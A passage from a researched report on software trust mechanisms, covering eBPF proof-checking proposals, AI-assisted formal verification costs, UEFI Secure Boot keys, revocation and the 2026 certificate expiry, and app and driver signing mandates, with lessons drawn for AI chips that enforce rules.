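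The general proof was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check. One example program added 8 kilobytes and 1.3 seconds. The kernel could perhaps store the result of the general check, but checking the example program would still take several hundred times longer than checking Necula and Lee's packet filters. Nelson and colleagues also thought it would be difficult to add a proof checker to Linux and to maintain proof generators written in Lean.

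*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires more work from programmers, who annotate their source code with the facts that a proof needs. A special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, where a small checker tests them. Programmers who are willing to write the annotations can get a wider range of programs accepted.

Sun's eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, keeps the existing verifier. When the verifier is about to reject a program, the kernel works out a condition that would allow the verifier to continue. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove the condition, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel tests the proof. The proof for the unreachable −136 branch had 715 steps. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

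With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it previously rejected. Many of the 512 came from compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings. The result is good evidence that BCF can overcome the verifier's imprecision, but it doesn't measure what share of developers' everyday rejections BCF would prevent.

Sun sent BCF to the Linux developers on 6 November 2025. Eight days later, the eBPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov (2025) replied in *Re*, "This is not a review yet". He said that many of the failures looked similar and asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three in Sun's paper. If there were only a few, ordinary fixes might be enough. Sun replied with more examples that small improvements would not easily solve. The archived discussion ends there, with no review and no decision to merge BCF. Fink's proposal for a conference in October 2026 still describes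 the kernel as finding the proofs itself. Reviewers are also short of time. Alden (2026), in *BPF in the agentic era*, reported a "deluge" of eBPF patches awaiting review.

Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have built another prototype, in which a program outside the kernel finds loop invariants and limits on pointers and puts them into a certificate. The kernel then checks the certificate using a fixed set of rules designed for eBPF. Early experiments suggest that this works particularly well on larger programs, where the current verifier has to explore many paths, but the prototype supports only some eBPF programs. Fink considers the safety policy, which for now is in effect the verifier's code, a central design problem. The policy has to cover every instruction, helper function and kernel resource that a program can use, and change when they do.

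According to LWN's *Leading items*, other researchers have tried to prove parts of the existing verifier correct, which would reduce bugs without extra work for developers. Jia and colleagues propose removing the verifier. Developers would instead write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and a trusted compiler would check and sign them.

eBPF is already getting signatures without the switch to Rust. Singh's *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (2026) is part of a dispute over whether Linux needs a second signing scheme for eBPF programs. According to the Linux news site LWN, Singh argues that a system can already refuse unsigned programs. A signature doesn't establish that a program is safe, but that may matter less than it seems, because most eBPF programs come from someone the machine's owner already trusts. Kernel developers have resisted letting unprivileged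 users load them.

### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the best-known example of how much work proofs used to take. Its developers proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires, which is a far stronger result than memory safety. They needed about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C.

AI has made writing machine-checked proofs much faster. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about the CertiRocq compiler, which took about 96 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The paper also reports that a Microsoft team used AI to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof.

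*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes LemmaNet, a tool that proves verification conditions for C programs, with a conventional checker testing the results. Separating proving from checking suits proof-carrying code well, because the recipient never had to trust whoever wrote the proof. The proving stage cost an average of $0.36 per condition on one set of programs and $1.03 on another.

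*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts about 70,000 separate proof goals in seL4's verification, or 140,000 including earlier versions. Proving them with AI at $12.60 each, the average cost reported for another AI system on its benchmarks, would now cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. Twenty person-years at $150,000 a year would cost $3 million. At the higher of LemmaNet's averages, about $1.03 per goal, 70,000 goals would cost about $72,000, although LemmaNet's goals may be easier to prove than seL4's.

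These calculations hold only if the AI can prove every goal. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a typical seL4 theorem that existing models failed to prove, even after trying several times to repair their proofs using the error messages. Progress since then has been quick. By October, the system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) had the best results on all five of its program-verification benchmarks and reached 100% on two, while costing up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor.

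Benchmarks leave out some of the difficulty. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks consisted almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. They omitted concurrency and detailed reasoning about shared memory, both of which are common in operating systems. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still so expensive that it was rare in production.

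### Cheaper specifications are a separate problem

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can now write some proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. People had expected the task to take years. But the theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. Software rarely comes with such a short, agreed statement of what must be proved.

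ClawdBytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This guarantee is useful and easy to state, but a program that didn't compress files at all would also satisfy it, so anyone who cares about the size of the output needs another specification. The theorem also covers only the Lean version, and the evidence that this version behaves like the original zlib came from tests.

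Specifications can take little work to write when there is already something to compare a program with. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, with about two days of human effort instead of an estimated 2.75 years, partly because one definition of a correct translation covered every case. The same approach can work for a compiler that has to preserve the meaning of programs, but it is less useful for a new safety policy, which has no earlier version to match.

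AI can also suggest specifications. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues had agents translate unverified code into a formal language and infer what the code was supposed to do. But a specification inferred from code may include the code's mistakes, and someone still has to decide whether it matches what the recipient wants. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly reports, from experience with Lean, that much of the work is choosing abstractions and analysing requirements.

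Making proofs easier to produce will help with upkeep when only the proofs are out of date. For example, slides from Lean (2026) describe a project to verify SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, while engineers continue to change the code. An AI agent could try to repair the proofs after each change, and the checker would catch its mistakes. In Wasmtime, though, the checker was out of date, and in eBPF the policy keeps changing. AI could write new rules for either one, but these rules are part of the trusted computing base, so a mistake in them could let unsafe programs through. People would have to review the rules or verify them some other way.

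AI is improving the substitutes as well. Wasmtime's developers used AI tools to find 11 of the 12 vulnerabilities that the Bytecode Alliance announced in April 2026. The search took three weeks and found nothing new in its final week. They now plan to require AI bug-hunting for every new feature at their highest level of support. They also plan to check the formal model of Cranelift's instruction rules against every change to those rules, so that the model can't go out of date again.

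## Secure boot: who holds the keys and how bad code is revoked

Signatures avoid most of the work that held back proof-carrying code, because nobody has to prove anything about the program. UEFI Secure Boot uses signatures to check the software that starts a PC. UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is a standard for firmware, the built-in software that runs first when a computer is turned on. Antivirus programs have trouble finding malware that loads before the operating system, and the signature check is meant to block it.

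### From firmware to kernel

Secure Boot depends on four stores of keys and hashes in the PC's firmware. The manufacturer fills these stores before sale. Most of the keys come in certificates, which are files that combine a public key with its holder's name and an expiry date.

| Store | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key, usually the manufacturer's | Authorises changes to the key-exchange keys |
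| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | One or more keys, usually including Microsoft's | Authorise changes to the two lists below |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Identifies software that may run |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes | Identifies software that may not run |

When the PC starts, the checks run in this order:

1. The firmware starts. It is the root of trust for everything that follows.
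2. The firmware checks each program it is about to load. These include the boot loader, which starts the operating system, and option ROMs, small programs stored on hardware such as graphics cards.
3. It looks for the program on the forbidden list first. If there is no match, it looks on the allowed list. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), it treats a program that matches neither list as untrusted.
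4. The boot loader checks the next stage. On a Windows PC, the boot loader is Windows Boot Manager, which Microsoft signs. Most Linux systems use a small loader called the shim, which Microsoft also signs.
5. The shim contains the Linux distributor's own certificate. It uses this to check a larger boot loader, usually GRUB, and the kernel.

Microsoft signs only the shim, so Linux distributors don't have to ask Microsoft to sign every new kernel. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, says the shim goes through a public security review before Microsoft signs it.

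### The dispute over Windows 8

In 2011, Microsoft announced that manufacturers would have to enable Secure Boot on any PC sold with a Windows 8 logo. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer then at Red Hat, warned that a PC with only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would not start Linux. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to change their software, said Secure Boot should be called "restricted boot" if owners couldn't override it. It asked manufacturers to let owners turn Secure Boot off or install their own keys.

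Microsoft's certification rules of December 2011 required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let someone physically at the machine both disable Secure Boot and change its keys. On devices with ARM processors, which at the time were mostly tablets, the rules forbade manufacturers to let anyone disable it. The ARM rule affected far fewer people because Microsoft dominated the PC market but had hardly any share of the tablet market.

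The off switch didn't fully solve the problem for Linux, because new users would have had to find a setting in the firmware menus before they could try it. In 2012, the Red Hat-sponsored Fedora project decided to have Microsoft sign a small loader, and other distributors followed. The Free Software Foundation objected to making Linux depend on Microsoft's approval. Debian (2026), another distributor, still acknowledges that Microsoft's position as gatekeeper is "very unpopular in some quarters".

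This compromise gave almost everyone a reason to accept Secure Boot. Manufacturers could install only Microsoft's certificates and sell the same PC to Windows and Linux users. Linux distributors didn't have to persuade dozens of manufacturers to add their keys, and owners who disliked the arrangement could opt out. Debian reports that nearly every PC with an Intel-compatible processor now includes Microsoft's certificates.

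Secure Boot couldn't force a rule on unwilling owners, because they could turn it off. Microsoft let manufacturers leave out the off switch starting with Windows 10 in 2015, though on most machines owners can still change the list of trusted keys, according to *Key Management*, a slide from a talk on Secure Boot. Secure Boot's success on PCs is therefore evidence that a signature check can spread when owners can bypass it. An AI chip that enforced a government's rules couldn't let its owner bypass the check.

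### When signed code turns out to be unsafe

A signature stays valid after someone finds a bug in the program. The developer can release a corrected boot loader, but an attacker can put the old one back on the disk, and the firmware will accept it. To prevent this, every machine that trusts the signer has to add the old version to its forbidden list.

In 2016, two researchers known as my123 and slipstream disclosed that Microsoft had signed a policy file that let developers test unsigned software. Older versions of Windows Boot Manager would accept the file on devices it was never meant for. Microsoft said the technique required physical access and administrator rights on ARM devices, and did not apply to desktop PCs. Nobody published a reliable count of the devices at risk. Microsoft issued patches in July and August, a few months after the researchers reported the flaw. But the researchers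 argued that Microsoft could never revoke every old boot manager, because installation discs, recovery partitions and backups still contained old copies.

BootHole, a memory error in GRUB that researchers disclosed in July 2020, let an attacker with administrator rights run unsigned code during start-up. Nearly every PC with Secure Boot was exposed, including those that had never run Linux, because they trusted the Microsoft certificate that validated vulnerable Linux loaders. Microsoft did not begin distributing the new forbidden-list entries through Windows Update until January 2021.

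The delay was longer with BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling by late 2022. It exploited a flaw in Windows Boot Manager that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022 without revoking the old versions. The security company ESET confirmed in March 2023 that BlackLotus could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. There is no reliable figure for infections, but any PC that still accepted the old boot managers was exposed.

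Microsoft released a revocation for a related flaw in May 2023 but left it off by default. Too many boot managers were vulnerable to list individually, so the full fix was to revoke the 2011 certificate used to sign them all. This would also block older installation and recovery discs. In guidance before the 2026 expiry, Microsoft was still telling organisations that its new certificates would help them apply the BlackLotus mitigations.

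PKfail affected the platform key itself. In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped almost 900 device models with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and its private key had leaked. Anyone who had the private key could authorise new key-exchange keys and use them to change the lists of allowed and revoked code. Some of the affected firmware dated from 2012.

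To fix PKfail, each manufacturer had to replace the platform key through a firmware update, and each owner had to install it. Microsoft couldn't fix it by adding an entry to the forbidden list, because that list applies to software and can't revoke the platform key. The replacement had no single completion date, and models whose manufacturers had stopped supporting them might never get a new key.

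### Why revocation is slow

PC firmware typically has room for about 32 kilobytes of forbidden-list entries. BootHole alone required about 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up roughly 10 kilobytes. A few more incidents of that size would have filled the list.

The shim's developers responded by giving each boot component a generation number. The shim can then reject every version of GRUB whose generation is below a set minimum, so one short entry replaces many hashes. This saves space, but revocation can still disable working machines. In August 2024, Microsoft distributed a new minimum generation through Windows Update. Microsoft meant to exclude PCs that ran both Windows and Linux, but its software failed to detect some of them, and Linux would no longer start on those machines.

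Forbidding a whole certificate takes little space but affects far more software. Microsoft's 2011 certificate for outside developers covers option ROMs as well as Linux loaders. If a PC forbade it, a graphics or network card with an old option ROM might stop working. Red Hat reports that hardware manufacturers have no plans to revoke it soon, and Debian strongly advises against revoking any such certificate.

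Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a partial remedy. The replacement certificates include one for option ROMs and another for third-party boot loaders, so a PC can trust a graphics card's option ROM without trusting every Linux boot loader. In future, it should be easier to revoke one kind of software without disabling the other.

### The 2026 expiry

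Microsoft's original secure boot certificates lasted 15 years. According to Microsoft, the key-exchange certificate expired on 24 June 2026, the one for outside developers on 27 June, and the one for Windows boot managers on 19 October.

PCs kept working after those dates. *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation*, from Canonical, the company that makes Ubuntu Linux, explains that UEFI firmware doesn't check expiry dates when it validates signatures. A developer commenting on *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) explained why. PC clocks drift or reset, and an attacker with administrator rights can change them. Enforcing the dates would also have stopped many graphics and network cards from working in June 2026.

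Microsoft stopped using the old keys for new signatures when their certificates expired. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the 2023 replacements will still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but will not receive fixes or revocations for the early start-up process. The security company Eclypsium similarly warned that such a PC could not receive new revocations. The PC's forbidden list still blocks the old threats but can't block any that researchers discover later.

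Work on replacing the certificates started late. Debian cites a rule of thumb that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life, which for these would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created most of the replacements in June 2023 and didn't start signing Linux shims with the new key until October 2025, about eight months before the old certificate expired. It also updated Windows PCs in stages, and dates the first batch of "High Confidence" devices to January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

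Linux distributors got new shims signed with both the old and new keys. Such a shim starts on a PC that trusts either certificate. But Red Hat warns that it won't start if the PC has forbidden one of them, which gives manufacturers another reason not to forbid the 2011 certificate. Steve (2026), a Debian developer, reports in *It's dead, Jim!* that reviewers approved 21 shims after a push that began in May, and that Microsoft signed some of them in less than a day. Steve wrote after the June deadline that it didn't seem to have caused a disaster.

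Microsoft (2026) said on 29 June that the vast majority of PCs could install all the certificates automatically, but gave no figure. Edge reported an earlier estimate from Richard Hughes, who maintains the service that distributes firmware updates to Linux users. In July 2025, about 98% of key-exchange key updates and about 99% of allowed-list updates were succeeding. Hughes pointed out that even 1% of millions of users was "a fair few failures".

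Many of the failures came from the manufacturers' firmware. Hughes found that some PCs, especially older ones, lacked enough unbroken storage space for the new certificates. Resetting the firmware to its factory settings sometimes helped. One reply in the Ubuntu forum thread *Update secure boot certificates doesn't work, because not enough efivarfs space* suggested installing the certificates straight after a reset, before old forbidden-list entries could return. But Microsoft (2026) explains in a troubleshooting guide that a reset after a successful update can delete the new certificates. The firmware then rejects the new Windows Boot Manager, and the PC won't start.

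The guide also describes firmware that overwrote the allowed list instead of adding to it, so a PC that still had an old boot manager lost the certificate it needed to start. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes similar boot failures, which led to a block on separate allowed-list updates for some platforms, including HP and Fujitsu machines, until they received new firmware. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that some MSI motherboards ignored the updates while showing Secure Boot as enabled.

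Other PCs started but required a recovery key. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, can tie its key to a record of the start-up process in the TPM, and the new certificates changed that record. Users usually had to enter the recovery key only once. PCs that tried to start from a network before their own disk could require it at every restart, because the two routes used software signed under different certificates.

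Some machines can't complete the update. A new key-exchange key must be signed with the manufacturer's platform key, and some manufacturers never provided that signature for their older models. Microsoft says it cannot work around this and that users have no supported way to do so. Hughes knew of at least one manufacturer that had lost the private half of its platform key.

Canonical had deliberately discarded the private platform key for its virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hardware. It got round this by changing the virtual firmware so that it would add the new certificates itself. The firmware's developer could therefore change the trusted keys without the platform key. Control of such a system depends on who can replace its firmware as well as on who holds that key.

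Key-exchange updates also failed on some virtual machines running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) still listed the problem as unresolved in mid-July. Canonical paused its own rollout in June because of faults that affected some storage devices and PCs with encrypted disks.

The consequences for PCs without the new certificates are gradual. Canonical warned that Ubuntu systems without them might fail to install software updates from the last quarter of 2026. Debian concluded that the changeover had "not been handled well", but still advised users to keep Secure Boot on.

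### Chips that need a current list

Secure Boot lets a PC keep running when its lists are out of date. This is reasonable when the check protects the owner, who would usually prefer weaker protection to a computer that won't start. It would be a serious weakness in an AI chip that had to refuse certain workloads, because if a regulator withdrew approval for a program, an owner who wanted to keep using it could decline the update.

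The chip could instead stop working unless it had a recent list. To tell reliably how old its list was, it would need a protected clock or regular signed messages from outside, because the owner could set back an ordinary PC clock. Either could fail. If 1% of updates failed, as in Hughes's figures for the allowed list, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 that stopped working until someone repaired them.

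The rate for AI chips could be lower, because a few companies design most of them and professional staff maintain them in data centres. Microsoft, by contrast, had to update PCs from many manufacturers, some of which had stopped supporting their products. But uniform hardware also makes a single firmware fault more likely to affect every chip of a given model at once. Owners would have good reason to demand a grace period or an emergency override, and either would give a dishonest owner more time to run a forbidden workload.

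A chip designer could avoid some of the PC's problems by using generation numbers to save space, separate keys for different kinds of software, and backup keys in case the main one leaks or is lost. The designer could also practise replacing the keys while the old ones still worked. When Edge wrote about the approaching deadline in 2025, Linux developer Gerd Hoffman noted that "a KEK update has never happened before", so manufacturers didn't know from experience whether their firmware could handle one.

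## Rules that apps and drivers must be signed

Secure Boot checks only the software that starts a PC. A code-signing mandate extends the check to programs that people install later, which a device runs only if an approved party has signed them. Phone makers applied such rules to apps, and Microsoft applied one to drivers. Drivers let an operating system control hardware such as graphics cards, and many run inside the kernel.

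A typical mandate works like this:

1. The developer proves its identity, for example with a passport or company registration, and usually pays a fee.
2. The device's maker or a commercial certificate authority issues the developer a certificate.
3. The developer submits the program for review, which can mean anything from an automatic malware scan to testing by hand. Some mandates have no review.
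4. The developer or the reviewer signs the program.
5. The device checks that the signature leads back to a key it trusts.
6. If the program turns out to be harmful, the authority revokes the certificate, and devices that learn of this stop accepting it.

The main mandates differ in how closely anyone examines the code and in whether the device's owner can overrule the check.

| Mandate | Who approves | Review of the code | Can the owner override it? |
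|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian Signed (2006) | Symbian and phone makers | Tests, for apps with sensitive functions | Only for simple apps |
| Drivers on 64-bit Windows (2007) | Certificate authorities, then Microsoft from 2016 | None at first, later scans or tests | Yes, with a start-up option |
| iPhone apps (2008) | Apple | Automatic and human | No |
| macOS notarisation (2019) | Apple | Automatic malware scan | Yes, in the settings |
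| Android developer verification (2026) | Google | None, only an identity check | Yes, after a one-day wait |

### Symbian and Windows

Symbian was the leading smartphone system of the mid-2000s. On its phones from 2006, developers could sign a simple app with a key they made themselves, and the user then approved what the app did. An app that needed deeper access required a certificate, which cost about $200 a year, and often a paid test by an outside laboratory. The phone's manufacturer also had to approve any app that used the most sensitive functions.

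Developers got little in return for this trouble, since Nokia, the largest maker of Symbian phones, didn't open its own app shop until 2009. That year, a worm called Sexy Space got through the signing process, which relied on an automatic scan and human checks of a sample of apps. Symbian revoked the worm's certificate, but many phones checked for revocations only if their owners had turned the check on. Symbian lost its market to the iPhone and Android for many reasons, so its decline isn't evidence that signing drove developers away.

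Microsoft's rule for drivers lasted much longer. Only the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, which went on sale in January 2007, refused unsigned kernel drivers. Few people used 64-bit Windows at the time, and it needed new drivers anyway, so the rule broke very little. At first, a manufacturer could buy a certificate from a commercial authority and sign its drivers without showing them to Microsoft. In 2016, Microsoft began requiring its own signature on new drivers, but it exempted drivers signed with certificates from before late July 2015 to keep old hardware working. Attackers later exploited the exemption by backdating signatures on new malicious drivers.

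### Why Apple's rule held

Apple allowed no outside apps when it launched the iPhone in 2007. In July 2008, it opened the App Store and made it the only ordinary way to install them. Apple reviews and signs each app, and the phone won't run code whose signature doesn't trace back to Apple. Developers can load their own apps onto test phones, and companies can distribute internal apps to their staff, but both need certificates from Apple. Some owners have got round the rule by jailbreaking their phones, which removes Apple's restrictions.

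Existing users lost nothing under the rule because they had no earlier apps. Apple also designed the phone and its operating system, issued the certificates and owned the App Store, so it didn't have to negotiate with test laboratories or other manufacturers. Developers accepted a $99 annual fee and a 30% commission on sales because the store brought them paying customers. Users had one place to find apps and encountered little malware. Signing wasn't the only reason malware was rare, since iPhones also prevent apps from accessing each other's data.

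Central control also made revocation quick. In January 2019, Apple found that Facebook had used a certificate meant for internal apps to give the public an app that collected data about its users. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's staff immediately lost access to their internal apps.

Apple was more cautious about restricting Macs, whose owners had installed software from anywhere for decades. Since macOS Catalina in 2019, Macs have by default blocked new programs from outside the Mac App Store unless Apple has notarised them. For notarisation, the developer signs the program with a certificate from Apple, and Apple scans it for known malware. Owners can override the block in the Mac's settings.

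Macs also contact an Apple server to check whether a developer's certificate is still valid. In November 2020, that server slowed down, and many Macs took minutes to open ordinary apps. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem, because a Mac skips the check when it can't reach the server.

An AI chip maker could have some of Apple's advantages, particularly if it also supplied the chip's software. But an iPhone developer can sell one reviewed app to millions of people, which spreads the cost of the review. An AI company often writes training code for its own use and may change it every day. The company would also get little protection or convenience in return.

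### What valid signatures failed to stop

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, contained drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The certificate authority revoked the Realtek certificate only in July 2010, after researchers had found the malware. By September, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers. It ran on 32-bit Windows, which didn't require signed drivers, so the stolen keys mainly helped it avoid suspicion, but they would have met the signing requirement on 64-bit Windows too.

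Such thefts were fairly common. In 2017, researchers at the University of Maryland identified 189 malware samples with valid signatures, made with 111 certificates. The authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates.

Reviewers have also approved malware. In 2023, the security company Sophos reported finding 133 malicious Windows drivers with valid signatures, 100 of which Microsoft had signed. In 2020, Apple notarised a version of Shlayer, a common Mac adware program. In 2015, developers who used a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools unknowingly built malicious code into their iPhone apps. Apple approved more than 2,500 of these apps, and about 128 million people downloaded them, according to internal emails later disclosed in court. These figures cover only what researchers or the companies noticed, and nobody knows how much malware the rules kept out.

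Old signed drivers pose the same problem as old boot loaders. An attacker can install one with a known flaw, then use the flaw to control the kernel and shut down antivirus software. In 2019, Eclypsium found more than 40 vulnerable drivers from at least 20 companies, all with valid signatures.

Microsoft keeps a list of drivers that Windows should block, and began enforcing it by default in Windows 11 in 2022. The same year, the researcher Will Dormann found that many Windows 10 PCs had been using a list from 2019. Even a current list is incomplete, partly because blocking a driver can disable the hardware that depends on it.

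### The costs of a single gatekeeper

Developers could reach ordinary iPhone users only through Apple's App Store. Apple told US regulators in 2009 that it approved 95% of apps within 14 days but turned down about 20% of submissions in their original form. Some refusals protected Apple's own products. In 2008, it rejected the app Podcaster for duplicating a function of iTunes, and the following year it kept Google's telephone service, Google Voice, out of the store.

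Governments can use the same control. Apple reported removing 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, 1,435 of them for China. In 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, it removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. In October 2025, at the US Justice Department's request, it removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration officers. Developers can still offer a Mac program on a website after Apple removes it from the App Store, but in most countries they can't do this with an iPhone app.

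### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms may treat the businesses that depend on them. Since March 2024, it has obliged Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other companies' app stores. The act still permits measures that are strictly necessary to protect a device's integrity. Apple requires notarisation for every app from these stores, which involves an automatic scan and a limited human review. Unlike Mac owners, iPhone owners can't override the result.

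Apple has fewer grounds to refuse an app when notarising it than when reviewing it for its own shop. In February 2025, Apple notarised a pornography app called Hot Tub for an outside shop while publicly objecting to the app. But Apple can still cause delays. Epic Games said in July 2024 that Apple had twice rejected its games shop because the buttons looked too much like the App Store's. Apple approved the shop after Epic complained in public.

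The best-known penalties under the act have concerned commercial terms rather than signing. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in 2025, according to *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (Xinhua, 2026). In July 2026, it fined Google €430 million for preventing developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its Play Store. Google replied that the Commission's demands would create a loophole around its app reviews and could put users at risk (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*).

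That month, Apple also lost a court challenge to its status as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system and the App Store (iClarified, *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules*, 2026). In August, Apple (2026) announced new terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission over apps distributed outside the App Store. The terms replaced a fee for each installation with a 5% commission on digital sales in those apps, and let more companies run their own app stores.

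Apple's new EU App Store terms left notarisation in place. In *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) liked the simpler fees but thought that the EU had been "tricked or surrendered". He also quotes a commenter who argued that the Digital Markets Act entitles developers to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. The act has changed who can sell iPhone apps and what they pay, but every app still needs Apple's approval.

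### Google's rule for Android developers

Android apps have always carried signatures, but developers could make their own keys without telling anyone who they were. The signature let a phone confirm that an update came from the same developer as the original app. Users could also "sideload" apps, or install them from outside an official app store.

In August 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that Google would require a verified developer to register every app before people could install it on a certified device. Certified devices, which come with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, an app store for open-source apps (cited in *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, The Hacker News, 2026). Developers would have to show government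 identification, pay $25 and list their apps. A Google service on the phone would then check whether an app was registered.

Frey, a Google vice-president, compared the rule to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the search of passengers' bags. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. The rule was meant to stop people who spread malware from returning under a new name each time Google removed one of their apps. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan, and those countries were to be among the first where it took effect.

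Google's main evidence was that it had found over 50 times more malware from internet sideloading than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised the figure to over 90 times. This is good evidence that sideloading is riskier, but weaker evidence for identity checks, because Google also reviews the apps on Play, which may explain much of the difference. Frey said that identity checks on Play had helped since 2023, but gave no figures.

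F-Droid warned in September 2025 that the rule would end its project. F-Droid compiles apps from public source code and signs many of them itself. It said it couldn't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps in its own name would in effect seize the exclusive right to distribute them. It also argued that Google already had a remedy in Play Protect, which scans certified devices and disables known malware from any source.

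Fifty-four organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Tor Project, have signed Keep Android Open's open letter of February 2026, *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution*. They object that Google would control distribution far beyond its own app store and could disable any app on nearly every Android phone. Google would also hold a database of developers' identities, which governments might demand to see. Sanctions prevent Google from registering some developers, and others could face prosecution for their work on internet freedom.

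The letter said that Google had presented no evidence that Android's existing safeguards were insufficient. That overlooks a weakness in Play Protect. Users can turn it off, as the letter itself notes, and a scammer on the phone can persuade a victim to do so. A scan for known malware may also miss a new app. The European Pirate Party's *EPP Google Android Developer Verification policy paper* (2026) supported the letter but accepted that sideloaded malware does real harm. The dispute depends largely on how much of that harm comes from repeat offenders whom an identity check would stop, and neither side has published a figure.

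Google made two concessions. Students and hobbyists could share apps with up to 20 devices, a limit later raised to 50, without paying a fee or providing identification. Experienced users could still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) described in March. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day. They then confirm their identity again and can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

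Restarting the phone ends a scammer's call or remote connection, and the wait gives a frightened victim time to think or ask for help. The wait would do less against a scammer who has spent weeks winning the victim's trust. People who install apps from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, don't have to wait.

Critics weren't satisfied. In a poll of *Android Authority* readers, 82% called the process overkill or said it made Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*), though these readers are probably keener on sideloading than most people. Keep Android Open pointed out that Google delivers the process through its Play Services software, so Google could restrict or remove it without updating the operating system. Apple made its equivalent on Macs harder to use in 2024, when it removed a shortcut that let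 owners open programs it hadn't notarised without going into the settings.

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but it was narrower than Google had first announced. It covered only apps from seven participating app stores, including Google Play and the Samsung and Xiaomi stores. Google had said in June that over 99% of Play developers' apps were already registered, so few users were likely to notice a change.

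Seven weeks later, Google announced that the worldwide rollout would begin in January 2027. The disputed part of the rule, its effect on sideloading and independent shops, had not yet begun in the first four countries when Ars Technica remarked of them that "Apparently, nothing exploded" (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027*, 2026). Google hasn't reported whether fraud fell.

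Google also said that registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Most installs come from large shops, so unregistered apps could make up a much larger share of installs elsewhere. If one install in 50 came from outside the large shops, a third of those could involve unregistered apps and the total would still exceed 99%. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rollout starts with the same seven shops and will spread to every source of apps over several months. F-Droid's users will then have to use the advanced flow for any app whose developer hasn't registered.

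## The TPM and why remote attestation of PCs did not spread

Unlike a code-signing mandate, remote attestation has no effect unless an outside party requests a report and acts on it. On PCs, the report comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor built to the specifications of the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. Manufacturers put TPMs in hundreds of millions of PCs, but for many years outside services rarely requested reports from home users' PCs.

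### How the TPM records a start-up

A TPM contains registers that hold hashes. They start at zero when the computer is turned on. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

> new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them.

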